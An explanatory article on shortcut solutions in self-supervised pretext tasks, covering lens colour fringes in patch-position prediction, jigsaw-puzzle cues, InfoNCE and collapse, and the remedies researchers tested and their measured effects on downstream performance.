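# Shortcut solutions to pretext tasks in self-supervised learning

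## What pretext tasks are for, and what counts as a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on labels that a program computes from the data itself, so nobody has to annotate the data by hand. The network trains on an invented problem called the pretext task, such as working out where in a photograph a small patch came from. Researchers don't need the answers, but they expect a network that can solve the problem to have learned something about objects, scenes or language that they can reuse for a task they do care about, called the downstream task. However, photographs, texts and videos are full of incidental patterns, and a network can often use one of them to solve the pretext task while learning very little that is useful elsewhere. Researchers call such a solution, or the cue behind it, a shortcut.

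### Pretraining and reuse

Self-supervised learning has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns the pretext task on a large unlabelled dataset. Engineers then discard the last layers, which produced the answers, and keep the encoder, which turns an input into a vector of numbers. This vector is the input's representation, and the purpose of pretraining is to learn how to produce it. In the second stage, engineers use the encoder for the downstream task, where labels are usually scarce.

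A typical image task comes from Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. They cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained a network to classify which of eight positions, such as above or upper left, the second held relative to the first. The photographs were the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, used without their human labels. They expected a system to place one patch relative to another much more easily if it recognised what the patches showed, since recognising a wheel, for example, helps to predict where the rest of the car is.

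The idea was applied to text first. The skip-gram model predicts the few words before and after a given word. After training, people discard the predictions and keep the word vectors, which are useful for tasks such as measuring how close two words are in meaning. Doersch and colleagues called this context prediction just a "pretext" for learning good vectors, and they wanted to do the same for images.

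### How to tell whether a representation is any good

One of the two usual measures is fine-tuning, which Noroozi and Favaro (2016) describe in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* as updating the pretrained weights to solve another task. Doersch and colleagues did this for object detection on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. Their network scored 39.8% mean average precision when it started from random weights and 46.3% when it started from weights pretrained on the patch task. A network pretrained on ImageNet's human labels reached 54.2%.

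The other is linear evaluation, in which researchers freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its representations. For example, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, fitted a logistic regression to frozen features and reported its accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories. Linear evaluation tests what the pretext task taught more directly than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning can improve a mediocre encoder by changing any of its weights. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, still count linear evaluation among the most popular methods.

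However, a linear classifier can miss information that the representation contains. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, pretrained a network on speech and tested how well classifiers could identify the phone (the unit of speech sound) from its representations. A linear classifier got 64.6% right. Adding one hidden layer raised this to 72.5%, not far below the 74.6% of a network trained with labels throughout. Some of the information was therefore present in a form that a linear classifier could not use. A poor linear score is stronger evidence that a feature is hard to extract than that it is missing.

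### Views, pairs and the InfoNCE loss

Contrastive learning, which became popular around 2020, requires less invention than a puzzle like the patch task. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the program makes two altered versions of each picture in a batch by randomly cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. These random changes are called augmentations, and each altered version is called a view. Two views of the same picture form a positive pair, and views of different pictures form negative pairs. Sentences can be augmented too. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, lists replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, and translating the sentence into another language and back.

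The pretext task is then to pick an input's partner out of a line-up. For one view, the anchor, the usual loss is InfoNCE, given here in the notation of Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(s(u, v_0)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} \exp\left(s(u, v_i)/\tau\right)}$$

- $u$ is the vector for the anchor, and $v_0$ the vector for its positive partner.
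- $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are the vectors for the $K$ negatives.
- $s$ is cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the experimenter chooses.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right candidate. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls. Training averages this value over many anchors. SimCLR computes the vectors with a small extra network on top of the encoder and discards that network afterwards. Van den Oord and colleagues, who named the loss, interpret it this way, as the cross-entropy for classifying the positive sample correctly. Their version had no temperature, which Whiteley notes was introduced in other work.

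To see the effect of temperature, suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 to the anchor, and two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.2. With $\tau = 1$, the model gives the positive a probability of 0.44, and the loss is 0.83. With $\tau = 0.1$, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. Lowering the temperature also raises the closer negative's share of the two negatives' combined weight in the denominator from 57% to 95%. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) describes this effect in general terms. A low temperature concentrates the penalty on the negatives most similar to the anchor, while a high one spreads it evenly. At extremely low temperatures, only the nearest one or two negatives count, and performance suffers badly.

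Nothing in the formula refers to what the pictures show. Any property that two views of one picture share, and that distinguishes them from the other candidates, will lower the loss. SimCLR's largest batch, 8,192 pictures, gives each anchor 16,382 negatives, and picking one candidate out of 16,383 takes only about 14 bits of information. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label from 1,024 categories contains only 10. A photograph therefore offers many ways to get 14 bits without using its category. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they tried their augmentations one at a time. The model could identify positive pairs almost perfectly, yet no single augmentation was enough to produce good representations.

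### Three definitions of a shortcut

Everyone who works on pretext tasks agrees that shortcuts exist, but not quite on what they are.

Doersch and colleagues, who were the first to discuss the problem, called shortcuts "trivial" solutions. They wrote that a designer must take care that "the task forces the network to extract the desired information", which in their case meant high-level semantics. They worried that textures or lines continuing from one patch into the next would give away the patches' positions, and later discovered that colour fringes from the camera lens (chromatic aberration) did too. Their definition depends on the designer's intention, which is natural when designing a task, but it doesn't specify what makes information "desired".

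Noroozi and Favaro defined shortcuts by reference to a second task instead of the intention. In their definition, a shortcut uses information that helps solve the pretext task but not a target task, such as detection. This can be tested. Their pretext task was a jigsaw of nine image tiles, and they normally left gaps between the tiles so that edges would not line up. Without the gaps, accuracy on the jigsaw rose from 88% to 98%, but the detection score after fine-tuning fell from 52.6 to 47.7, so edge continuity counts as a shortcut when detection is the target. It may not count as one for a different target task.

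In response to that objection, Minderer and colleagues define shortcuts without reference to a downstream task. They call them "easily learnable features that are predictive of the pretext label", and add that such features allow the network to stop learning once it has found them. They leave out later usefulness because whoever pretrains an encoder usually does not know what others will do with it. For example, a watermark in the corner of a photograph shows which way up the photograph goes, so a network can use it to predict the picture's rotation. The watermark seems useless if the downstream task is naming the object in the picture, but somebody might want to detect watermarks. They argue that for any potential shortcut, one could think of a downstream task that depends on it.

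The definitions differ on whether a dog's eyes, which also make a picture's orientation easy to identify, are a shortcut. Only the third definition counts them as one, and Minderer and colleagues give them as an example of a shortcut that is useful later on. Doersch and colleagues would presumably have been pleased with a network that found eyes, and Noroozi and Favaro's definition would not count eyes as a shortcut for any target task that involves recognising dogs.

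Minderer and colleagues trained a second network to remove easy cues from images, then combined the representations of the altered and unaltered images so that a later task could still draw on either. More generally, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Loss Is Not Enough* that factors a contrastive objective treats as nuisance may carry exactly the information some downstream task requires.

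The argument from the unknown downstream task seems right, but it does not show that all cues are equally worth having, and people who pretrain image encoders usually have object recognition or something close to it in mind. The definition also sets no threshold for "easily". A workable definition of "shortcut" keeps the emphasis on ease and restores the designers' intent, so that a shortcut is an easily learned cue that lets a model solve the pretext task without learning the features the designers wanted. The harm it does has to be measured separately on each downstream task.

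### Shortcuts and collapse

Pretraining can also fail through collapse, and the terms can be confusing because Balestriero and LeCun call collapse itself a "shortcut solution". They distinguish complete collapse, where the encoder gives every input the same or nearly the same vector, from dimensional collapse, where the vectors fill only a low-dimensional part of the available space.

The patch-position network had problems with both collapse and a shortcut. Doersch and colleagues report that in early runs it produced a uniform prediction over the eight positions, and the activations in two of its upper layers fell to zero. They fixed this with batch normalisation, which forces activations to vary from one example to the next. The colour fringes needed a separate remedy because they are real features of the photograph that indicate position. A network that uses them achieves a low loss by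 extracting this information, and its representations differ from patch to patch, whereas a collapsed network has extracted nothing.

The effect of collapse on the loss depends on the method. Under InfoNCE, identical vectors make all similarities equal, so each of the $K + 1$ candidates gets probability $1/(K+1)$ and the loss is $\log(K+1)$, the same as for uniform guessing. Training therefore pushes the encoder away from complete collapse. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) makes the same point by contrasting InfoNCE with a squared-error loss, which an encoder could minimise by representing every patch with the same constant vector. A collapsed encoder can also have a very low loss in methods that pull positive pairs together without using negatives. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), these methods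 have no repulsion to prevent collapse and depend instead on architectural constraints and optimisation tricks.

Complete collapse is easy to detect by checking whether the representations vary. The representations of an encoder that relies on a shortcut still vary. Dimensional collapse is harder to distinguish from a shortcut, because a representation that contained only one simple cue would also occupy few dimensions.

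### Why a held-out test does not help

In ordinary machine learning, the standard way to catch a network that has learned the wrong thing is to test it on data it did not train on. When Doersch and colleagues did this for the patch task, their network placed 39.5% of patches correctly on its training images and 40.3% on ImageNet validation images. Guessing would give 12.5%. They correctly concluded that the network had hardly overfitted.

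Overfitting means memorising particular examples, whereas a shortcut exploits a regularity. If similar lenses put colour fringes on both the training and the test photographs, a network that reads position from the fringes will do equally well on both. Testing on a random split of one collection cannot distinguish this network from one that has learned what the task was meant to teach, because the cue appears in both parts.

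Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no unified formal definition of shortcuts in supervised learning either. One of the accounts they list is that a shortcut gives high accuracy on data drawn like the training data but fails once the distribution shifts. New data for the same task can then expose the shortcut. In self-supervised learning, a shortcut may keep solving the pretext task on any new photograph, and the damage appears only when someone uses the encoder for a different task.

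More data is not a general remedy either. Zaliaduonis and colleagues studied an idealised contrastive setting in which a few hidden factors generate the data. They proved that when positive pairs vary only some of those factors, an encoder that distorts the underlying geometry can reach a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves it. This result concerns the expected loss with unlimited negatives, so a larger test set would only confirm that the distorting encoder has the lower loss. Longer training may worsen the problem. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model lost robust features during pretraining and learned shortcuts instead.

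In practice, researchers therefore rely on measuring downstream performance, which requires labels. Balestriero and LeCun present as a new finding that their method's training loss tracks linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet closely enough to choose between models without labels. *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task* (2025) still calls it an open challenge to predict how pretext tasks in general will affect a target task, and notes that a badly matched pretext task can leave a model performing worse than if it had been trained from scratch.

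## Lens colour fringes in patch-position prediction

Doersch and colleagues expected shortcuts in their patch task and took precautions, but none of the precautions stopped the network from using colour fringes. The fringes became one of the best-known shortcuts in self-supervised learning.

### The task and the cues its designers expected

To choose among the eight relative positions, the network passes each 96-pixel-wide patch through a separate branch of layers modelled on the image classifier AlexNet. The two branches share their weights, so they compute the same function, and only two layers near the end receive input from both. Doersch and colleagues chose this late fusion because they wanted a good representation of a single patch. With so few layers combining the patches, they expected the network to do most of its semantic processing on each patch separately.

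Taking both patches from the same photograph was already a precaution against shortcuts. The researchers had considered and rejected a different task, in which the network would detect whether one patch of an image had been replaced with a patch from another image. Differences in colour and lighting would have revealed the swap.

To deal with textures that continue from one patch to the next, they left a gap of 48 pixels, half a patch's width, between neighbouring patches. Long lines can cross that gap, so they also moved each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction.

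### How a fringe gives the position away

Glass bends different colours of light by different amounts, so a simple lens produces red, green and blue images of slightly different sizes. As Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) explain in *Dissecting Image Crops*, lens makers commonly correct this with a pair of lens elements that aligns two of the colours, such as red and blue. The green image is still slightly too small. Where a dark object meets a bright background, the green edge lies a little closer to the centre of the picture than the red and blue edges, and a thin green or purple fringe appears between them.

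Suppose that a lens makes the green image 0.4% smaller than the other two. An edge $r$ pixels from the centre then has its green copy $0.004r$ pixels too far in. A network could work out the relative position of two patches as follows:

1. In one patch, green sits 1 pixel to the right of red and blue. Green always moves towards the centre, so this patch lies to the left of the centre, at a distance of 1/0.004 = 250 pixels.
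2. In the other patch, green sits 0.424 pixels to the right, so this patch lies 106 pixels to the left of the centre.
3. The second patch is therefore 144 pixels to the right of the first, which is the spacing of horizontal neighbours in the task (96 pixels of patch plus 48 of gap).

Both patches come from one photograph and therefore from one lens, so the patch with the larger shift must be farther from the centre. The network can make this comparison without the 0.4% figure, which differs between lenses, and regardless of what the patches show, as long as they contain some edges.

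None of the precautions prevents this shortcut. The fringe appears at edges throughout a patch, so a gap between patches does not remove it. In the example, moving a patch by 7 pixels changes the colour shift by less than 0.03 of a pixel. Late fusion may even have encouraged the shortcut, because each branch can estimate its patch's place on the lens without seeing the other patch, whereas the network has to compare the patches to detect a line that continues across them.

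### How the cue came to light

Doersch and colleagues found the problem while looking at nearest neighbours. They took random patches, computed their representations with a single branch, and searched for the patches with the most similar representations. Wheels often matched wheels, as they had hoped. For some patches, however, the matches had similar fringes and came from the same place in other photographs, regardless of the patches' content. Unlike a held-out test, this check exposed the cue. It requires a person to look at the results but doesn't need labels.

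*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* tested whether colour fringes reveal a patch's position by training another network to predict the absolute coordinates of a single patch. The network's overall accuracy was not very high, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was .255, compared with .371 for always predicting the centre of the image. Removing the green–magenta component of the colours raised the error on the best 10% to .321.

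Selecting the best tenth of the images makes the network look more accurate than it is, since some images will be included by luck. Comparing .255 with .321 is fairer because both figures come from the same kind of selection. The comparison suggests that colour accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre.

They also wrote that the relative task becomes trivial once a network knows where patches are on the lens. That is right in principle, but this network's error of .255 is large. If the coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image, as the figure for chance suggests, the error is about the distance between two neighbouring patches, which were 144 pixels apart in images of very roughly 400 to 700 pixels a side. The fringes therefore helped this network estimate position in some photographs, but probably not accurately enough to make the relative task trivial.

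To test the cue, Van Hoorick and Vondrick later collected about 700,000 high-resolution photographs from Flickr and trained a network to identify which of 16 grid cells a patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. It tended to be confident about detailed patches, often with visible fringes, and unsure about smooth or blurry ones. They then shrank the green channel slightly in 3,500 test photographs, imitating a lens with stronger colour fringing, and the network's accuracy rose considerably. This is better evidence than the coordinate errors because the alteration changed the fringes but not the content.

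A second lens cue is vignetting, the darkening of photographs towards the corners. Exaggerating it also helped the network to place patches, and removing a colour component would not remove it. Many high-end modern lenses and processing programs make colour fringes practically invisible, so how much a network can gain from the fringes depends on which cameras took the training photographs.

### Two ways to remove the cue

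A network detects the fringe by comparing colour channels, so Doersch and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the comparison. One of them, colour dropping, leaves the network only one of the three channels in each patch. The program chooses that channel at random and replaces the other two with faint noise, whose standard deviation is about a hundredth of the remaining channel's.

The other method, projection, keeps most of the colour. It multiplies every pixel's red, green and blue values by the matrix

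$$B = I - \frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{aa^{\mathsf T}}, \qquad a = [-1,\ 2,\ -1]$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ is the direction in colour space that runs from magenta (red plus blue) to green. The product $aa^{\mathsf T}$ is the number 6, while $a^{\mathsf T}a$ is a three-by-three matrix. Multiplying by $B$ subtracts whatever part of a colour lies along $a$. Written out, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{6}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

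A greenish pixel might have red 100, green 150 and blue 90. Its component along $a$ is −100 + 300 − 90 = 110, and 110/6 is about 18.3. Subtracting 18.3 times $a$ adds 18.3 to red and blue and takes 36.7 from green, which gives about (118.3, 113.3, 108.3), a nearly grey pixel. The three values still add up to 340 and red still exceeds blue by 10, so the overall brightness and the contrast between red and blue do not change. But the new green value is the average of the three old ones, as the middle row of the matrix shows, so the green channel no longer holds any information of its own. People can hardly see the difference in an ordinary photograph.

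Projection doesn't erase the fringe completely. A pure green pixel, (0, 255, 0), becomes dark grey, (85, 85, 85), and a pure magenta one, (255, 0, 255), becomes light grey, (170, 170, 170). A grey strip remains between object and background, and its shade depends on the fringe's original colour. This could be one reason why the coordinate network still beat the centre guess after projection. Another could be how photographers frame pictures, since a patch of sky usually comes from the top.

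### What the fringe cost in 2015

On photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, the finished network placed 38.4% of patches correctly, against 12.5% for guessing. People do about as well as the network. When Doersch and colleagues took patches only from inside labelled objects, accuracy was 39.2%, so the network wasn't obviously relying on objects, although its accuracy on cars alone reached 45.6%.

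The two remedies did about equally well in object detection. Pretraining with colour dropping scored 46.3% and pretraining with projection scored 45.7%, against 39.8% for training from scratch. These scores don't show how much the fringes hurt detection, because the paper doesn't include a score for a network pretrained on untouched colours. It also doesn't give that network's accuracy on the patch task.

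The 2015 results therefore show that a network can learn to read position from the fringes, and that pretraining is useful once the fringes have been treated. The evidence that the fringes do harm is the odd nearest-neighbour matches, which show that, for some patches, the representation reflected the place on the lens more than the content. These matches don't measure how much a later task would suffer, so the results don't establish that leaving the fringes in makes the encoder worse at detecting objects.

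### Blurring the colour instead of removing it

Removing colour also has a drawback. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen pointed out in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2018) that a network that never receives the colour channels together has trouble learning colour patterns, such as filters that respond to one colour next to its opposite. Networks trained on ImageNet's human labels do develop such filters.

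Their alternative, chroma blurring, relies on human eyes seeing fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. The program converts the image to the Lab colour space, which has one channel for lightness and two for colour. It averages the colour channels over squares of 13 by 13 pixels, leaves the lightness unchanged, and converts the image back. This blends a fringe a pixel or two wide into the surrounding colour, while larger areas keep their original colour. In one of their examples, a green fringe on a goldfish's head turns red like the rest of the fish. The blurring sometimes makes very saturated areas bleed or fade.

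To measure how much colour treatment harms the learned features, they chose a downstream task in which colour matters, identifying 200 bird species. Birdwatchers identify species partly by colour pattern, so a treatment that damages colour features should do badly on this task. As a contrast, they also tested the identification of car models. They pretrained on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned on each task, and averaged the results of three training runs.

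The baseline followed the 2015 method with colour dropping and reached 62.3% on birds and 79.9% on cars. Replacing colour dropping with chroma blurring raised these to 64.3% and 80.8%. The gain on birds was about twice the gain on cars, which fits the idea that dropping had damaged colour features.

They also ran the comparison missing from the 2015 paper, using a version of the network with slightly different jitter. With untreated colours, it scored 65.0% on birds and 80.2% on cars. Colour dropping lowered these scores to 62.4% and 79.7%, while chroma blurring raised them to 65.2% and 81.0%. Colour dropping therefore hurt performance more than the shortcut it was meant to prevent, even on cars, which puzzled them. Blurring beat untreated colours by less than half a point on average, and this advantage shrank to 0.04 points when they added the rest of their improvements.

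The encoders did learn the colour fringe, since without blurring some first-layer filters still responded to it, but the most direct measurement available suggests that it did them very little harm. The more drastic of the two original remedies did clear harm. Fine-tuning may conceal part of the damage from the fringe, so linear evaluation with and without the fringe would be a stricter test.

Blurring may have become redundant because Mundhenk and colleagues also turned half of the images upside down and trained the network to identify both the orientation of the image and the arrangement of the patches. A fringe that indicates the upper left corner of an upright photograph indicates the lower right corner of an inverted one, so a network that relied on the fringe alone would be wrong half the time, or three quarters of the time with four rotations. Adding upside-down images raised the score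 by 0.9 points on birds and 2.2 on cars, though some of this gain presumably comes from learning how objects are normally oriented.

They also had doubts about the older precautions. A convolutional network can match simple patterns at any offset, so shifting patches at random may not stop it from joining up lines. Random shifts also obscure the distance between, say, an animal's head and its feet. Shifting all the patches by the same amount in the same direction worked slightly better. They added that matching some lines might even help the network learn low-level features.

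### Position prediction with transformers

Researchers returned to the task in the 2020s with vision transformers, networks that split an image into a grid of small patches and process them together. A transformer has no built-in information about where each patch belongs, so designers normally add a vector called a positional embedding to each patch. They can instead withhold these embeddings and train the network to predict the positions.

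Patch-position prediction proved too easy for transformers that see every patch during training. They solve it almost perfectly, according to *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy* (2022), which introduced a method called MP3. Caron, Houlsby and Schmid (2022), in *Location-Aware Self-Supervised Transformers for Semantic Segmentation*, attributed this to low-level cues, including chromatic aberration, colour and the continuity of edges.

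In LOCA, the network locates a small view of an image within a larger one. LOCA crops, rescales and colour-jitters the two views independently, so that their low-level statistics differ, and hides most of the larger view (80% by default). The LOCA paper describes the different statistics as only a partial defence. That seems right for fringes, because changing the colours of a whole view alters a fringe's hue but not the displacement between channels.

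LOCA's position task beat the single-view design by 7.6 points on a segmentation benchmark, where the network labels every pixel. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fringes, because the two designs also differ in when the patches can exchange information. Caron and colleagues did not test colour jitter separately or check whether the single-view network used fringes.

*DropPos* (2023) deals with easy solutions by hiding patches. The default version hides three quarters of them and withholds the positions of three quarters of those that remain. A version trained with every patch visible placed about 99% of patches correctly when it saw whole validation images, but it scored only 34.1 for object detection on the COCO benchmark, compared with 42.1 for the default version. On ImageNet classification after fine-tuning, it trailed by only one point.

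When the experimenters hid three quarters of the patches at test time, the first version's accuracy fell from 99% to 11%, while the default version still reached 67%. A lens fringe lies inside a patch and remains when the neighbouring patches are hidden, so the drop suggests that the first version relied mainly on neighbours, perhaps by joining up edges, since these patches have no gap between them. The evidence is indirect, because the network had also not been trained on such incomplete images.

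Hiding some patches does not remove the fringes from those that stay visible. *DropPos* uses only random cropping and resizing as augmentation during pretraining, and does not alter colour. The fringes may matter less than they did in 2015, because the network's input images are only 224 by 224 pixels, and a one-pixel colour shift in a larger photograph usually shrinks to a fraction of a pixel at that size. This is a guess, which could be tested by training once with chroma blurring and once without.

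Ayoughi, Abnar and colleagues (2025) came closer to the original task in *How PARTs assemble into wholes*. Their method, PART, takes patches from arbitrary places in an image instead of a fixed grid and trains the network to predict the horizontal and vertical distance between two of them. They cite the 2015 and 2018 papers but don't discuss colour fringes, even though fringes reveal this distance. Their patches can also overlap, in which case the network could find the distance by matching the shared pixels. The 2015 paper prevented this by leaving a gap between patches.

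PART is useful even if it does use such cues. It scored 42.4 on COCO detection, about the same as *DropPos* (42.1), and a version restricted to a grid scored 41.4. PART also worked on brain recordings of sleeping people, where it predicted the time between two stretches of signal. Those recordings involve no lens, and neither does the ultrasound video in *Self-Supervised Ultrasound-Video Segmentation with Feature Prediction and 3D Localised Loss* (2025), which adds the prediction of offsets in space and time to another pretext task.

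Position can also be a shortcut in tasks where the network does not have to predict it. *DuoJEPA* (2026) describes a network that translates representations of optical satellite images into those of radar images of the same place, patch by patch. If the loss only compares patches at the same position, the network can lower it by learning a pattern that varies with position but is the same for every image. The remedy is to train the network to match each translated patch to the right image from a set of candidates. A pattern common to all images raises the similarity of the right and wrong candidates equally, so learning it no longer lowers the loss.

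## Tile borders, brightness and resampling traces in jigsaw and counting tasks

Two neighbouring patches can look so alike that nobody could tell which goes where. Noroozi and Favaro therefore trained their network to solve a jigsaw puzzle of nine tiles. Only one tile fits in each place, so a tile that is ambiguous alone may be easy to place alongside the other eight. Nine tiles also offer more incidental cues than two patches do. The 2016 paper measured how much several of those cues lowered object detection performance.

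### The puzzle and the network

The program crops a 225-pixel square from a photograph, divides it into a three-by-three grid, cuts a 64-pixel tile from each cell, and shuffles the tiles. Nine tiles can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways. Noroozi and Favaro chose a fixed list of at most 1,000 of these permutations before training, which made the puzzle an ordinary classification problem in which the network outputs a probability for each permutation on the list.

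The obvious way to feed nine colour tiles into a network is to stack them as 27 input channels. Each filter in the first layer then covers the same small window in all nine tiles, so the network can compare their textures before recognising anything in them. A few layers later, the filters cover enough of each tile for the network to match one tile's right border to another's left border. Noroozi and Favaro found that a network built this way relied on such low-level comparisons, which require no understanding of the object in the picture.

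Their alternative, the context-free network, has nine branches with shared weights. Each branch processes one tile, and only the last fully connected layers receive input from all nine. This is the same late fusion as in the patch-position network, but with more branches. Processing the tiles separately reduced accuracy only slightly. When they trained the same design on ImageNet's human labels, it classified 57.1% of images correctly, compared with 57.4% for the standard AlexNet, which has more than twice as many parameters.

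They also checked whether recognising objects helps to solve jigsaws. They took an AlexNet trained on human labels, froze its first four layers and retrained the rest on jigsaws. It solved 83% of them, compared with 88% for a network trained only on jigsaws. A network can therefore solve most jigsaws using features learned for object recognition, as they intended, but it could still find an easier solution.

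### Four cues and their remedies

One shortcut is to memorise absolute positions. If a photograph always appeared as the same puzzle, the network could learn where each tile belongs from its appearance alone, without comparing it with the others. Each photograph therefore appears in about 69 different puzzles during training. A greedy algorithm builds the list of permutations used to shuffle the tiles, repeatedly adding the permutation farthest from those already chosen. This gives the list a large average Hamming distance (the number of places in which two permutations differ), so the same tile appears in many positions.

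Edges that continue from one tile to the next are another cue. Cutting each tile from a random place within a larger cell leaves a gap of varying width between tiles. The paper gives the average gap as 11 pixels in one passage and 21 in another.

Neighbouring tiles also tend to have similar brightness and contrast. Two tiles of clear sky are both bright and smooth, for example, while two tiles of foliage are darker and more varied. To remove this cue, the program normalises each tile separately:

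$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is a pixel value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in that tile. A pixel of 200 in a tile with mean 180 and standard deviation 20 becomes 1, and so does a pixel of 100 in a tile with mean 60 and standard deviation 40. This step keeps the pattern inside each tile but gives every tile mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the network can no longer use these two numbers to tell which tiles belong together.

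The fourth cue is the colour fringe from the lens. Noroozi and Favaro cropped the photographs to their central square, converted 30% of the training images to greyscale, and randomly shifted each tile's colour channels against one another by up to two pixels. The fringe in the lens example above was one pixel wide at 250 pixels from the centre, so these shifts would largely mask it.

### What each remedy was worth

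Noroozi and Favaro then left out each remedy in turn, except the varied permutations, which they tested separately. They fine-tuned each resulting encoder for object detection on PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Training | Jigsaws solved (%) | Detection (mean average precision, %) |
|---|---|---|
| All remedies | 88 | 52.6 |
| No gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| No per-tile normalisation | 90 | 43.5 |
| No colour jittering | 89 | 51.1 |

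Leaving out any of the remedies made the network better at jigsaws and worse at detection. The network without gaps had the highest jigsaw accuracy of the four but came third in detection, so choosing a network by jigsaw accuracy would not have picked the best one for detection.

The gain in jigsaw accuracy was also a poor predictor of the loss in detection. Closing the gaps raised jigsaw accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection by 4.9, whereas dropping the normalisation raised jigsaw accuracy by only 2 and lowered detection by 9.1. This is probably because a cue raises jigsaw accuracy only by solving puzzles the network could not already solve. A network that could solve most puzzles by recognising parts may switch to using brightness for them, so its accuracy hardly changes although it learns much less.

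Without normalisation, pretraining barely improved the score. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro, 2017) reports 43.4 on the same benchmark for a network that starts from random weights, only 0.1 below the unnormalised jigsaw network. Normalisation also changes the scale of the input, which affects how well a network trains, so the brightness cue may not account for the whole nine-point difference.

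The paper is inconsistent about colour fringes. Its introduction lists not having to handle chromatic aberration as an advantage of jigsaws, yet the experiments include three measures against it. Leaving out one of these, colour jittering, lowers the score by 1.5 points, but with only one score per setting, a difference that small could be partly chance. The fringes did not stop the network from learning useful features, since a network trained without blocking them still developed units that responded to faces and to dogs' heads, necks and legs.

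The remedies ranked differently in a smaller experiment. Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, trained a network on four-tile puzzles made from 96-pixel images and averaged the results over ten runs. Cutting the tiles from random places helped later classification the most, occasional grey images helped slightly, and per-tile normalisation had no effect. The brightness cue may therefore be less important with other image sizes, grids and networks than it was in 2016. Combining all three remedies worked less well than random cutting alone, on both the puzzle and the later task. Keshav and Delattre attribute this to each remedy also removing some useful information. They got better results by starting with whole tiles and cropping more heavily as training went on.

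In *Iterative Reorganization with Weak Spatial Constraints*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2018) kept the gaps between tiles and also mirrored each tile with a probability of one half, so that edges would rarely line up. The share of puzzles solved completely fell from 32.2% to 3.4%, while classification on PASCAL VOC after fine-tuning rose from 66.6% to 68.1%. Detection barely changed (51.8% to 51.9%). They attribute the improvement to the network relying less on continuity between pixels. But mirroring also hides which way a face or a car is pointing, so part of the fall in puzzle accuracy must come from losing legitimate evidence.

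### How hard the puzzle should be

These results might suggest that harder puzzles are always better. Noroozi and Favaro's experiments with the list of permutations contradict this:

| Permutations | Average Hamming distance | Jigsaws solved (%) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 71 | 53.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.35 | 62 | 51.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 54 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 8.08 | 88 | 52.6 |
| 35 | 8.13 | 94 | 52.6 |
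| 10 | 8.57 | 97 | 49.2 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 99 | 49.7 |

With only six or ten permutations, the task is too easy and the detection score is lower. Using 1,000 dissimilar permutations makes the puzzle harder and gives the best detection score. Making those 1,000 permutations more alike makes the puzzle harder still, but lowers the score. They concluded that a good self-supervised task is "neither simple nor ambiguous". If two permutations differ only in the order of two tiles of blue sky, understanding the image doesn't help to identify the right one.

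Wei and colleagues dispute that similar puzzles do harm. Their network predicts the position of each tile and the relative position of each pair, instead of choosing a permutation from a list, so it can handle all 362,880 permutations. It transferred best when they used all of them and slightly worse when they used 1% or 10%. They conjecture that long lists caused trouble in earlier work because a classifier needs more parameters for each permutation added.

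That can't explain the first three rows of the table, where the list always has 1,000 entries and the classifier is the same size. One explanation that fits both papers is that the methods score near misses differently. In Noroozi and Favaro's design, swapping two identical tiles of sky is as wrong as scrambling the whole picture, whereas Wei and colleagues' network still gets credit for the other seven tiles. Another is that tiles move less when the permutations are alike, which brings back the absolute-position shortcut. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations.

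### Jigsaws without gaps in multimodal models

In *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that jigsaws became less popular than other pretext tasks because they gave weaker results and did not scale as well to large models and datasets. The researchers reused the nine-tile puzzle as extra training for a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model writes the order of the tiles and receives a reward of 1 if the whole order is right, or a much smaller reward if only some tiles are in place. Without this partial reward, the model did not learn the nine-tile puzzle at all. Four-tile puzzles produced smaller improvements than nine-tile ones.

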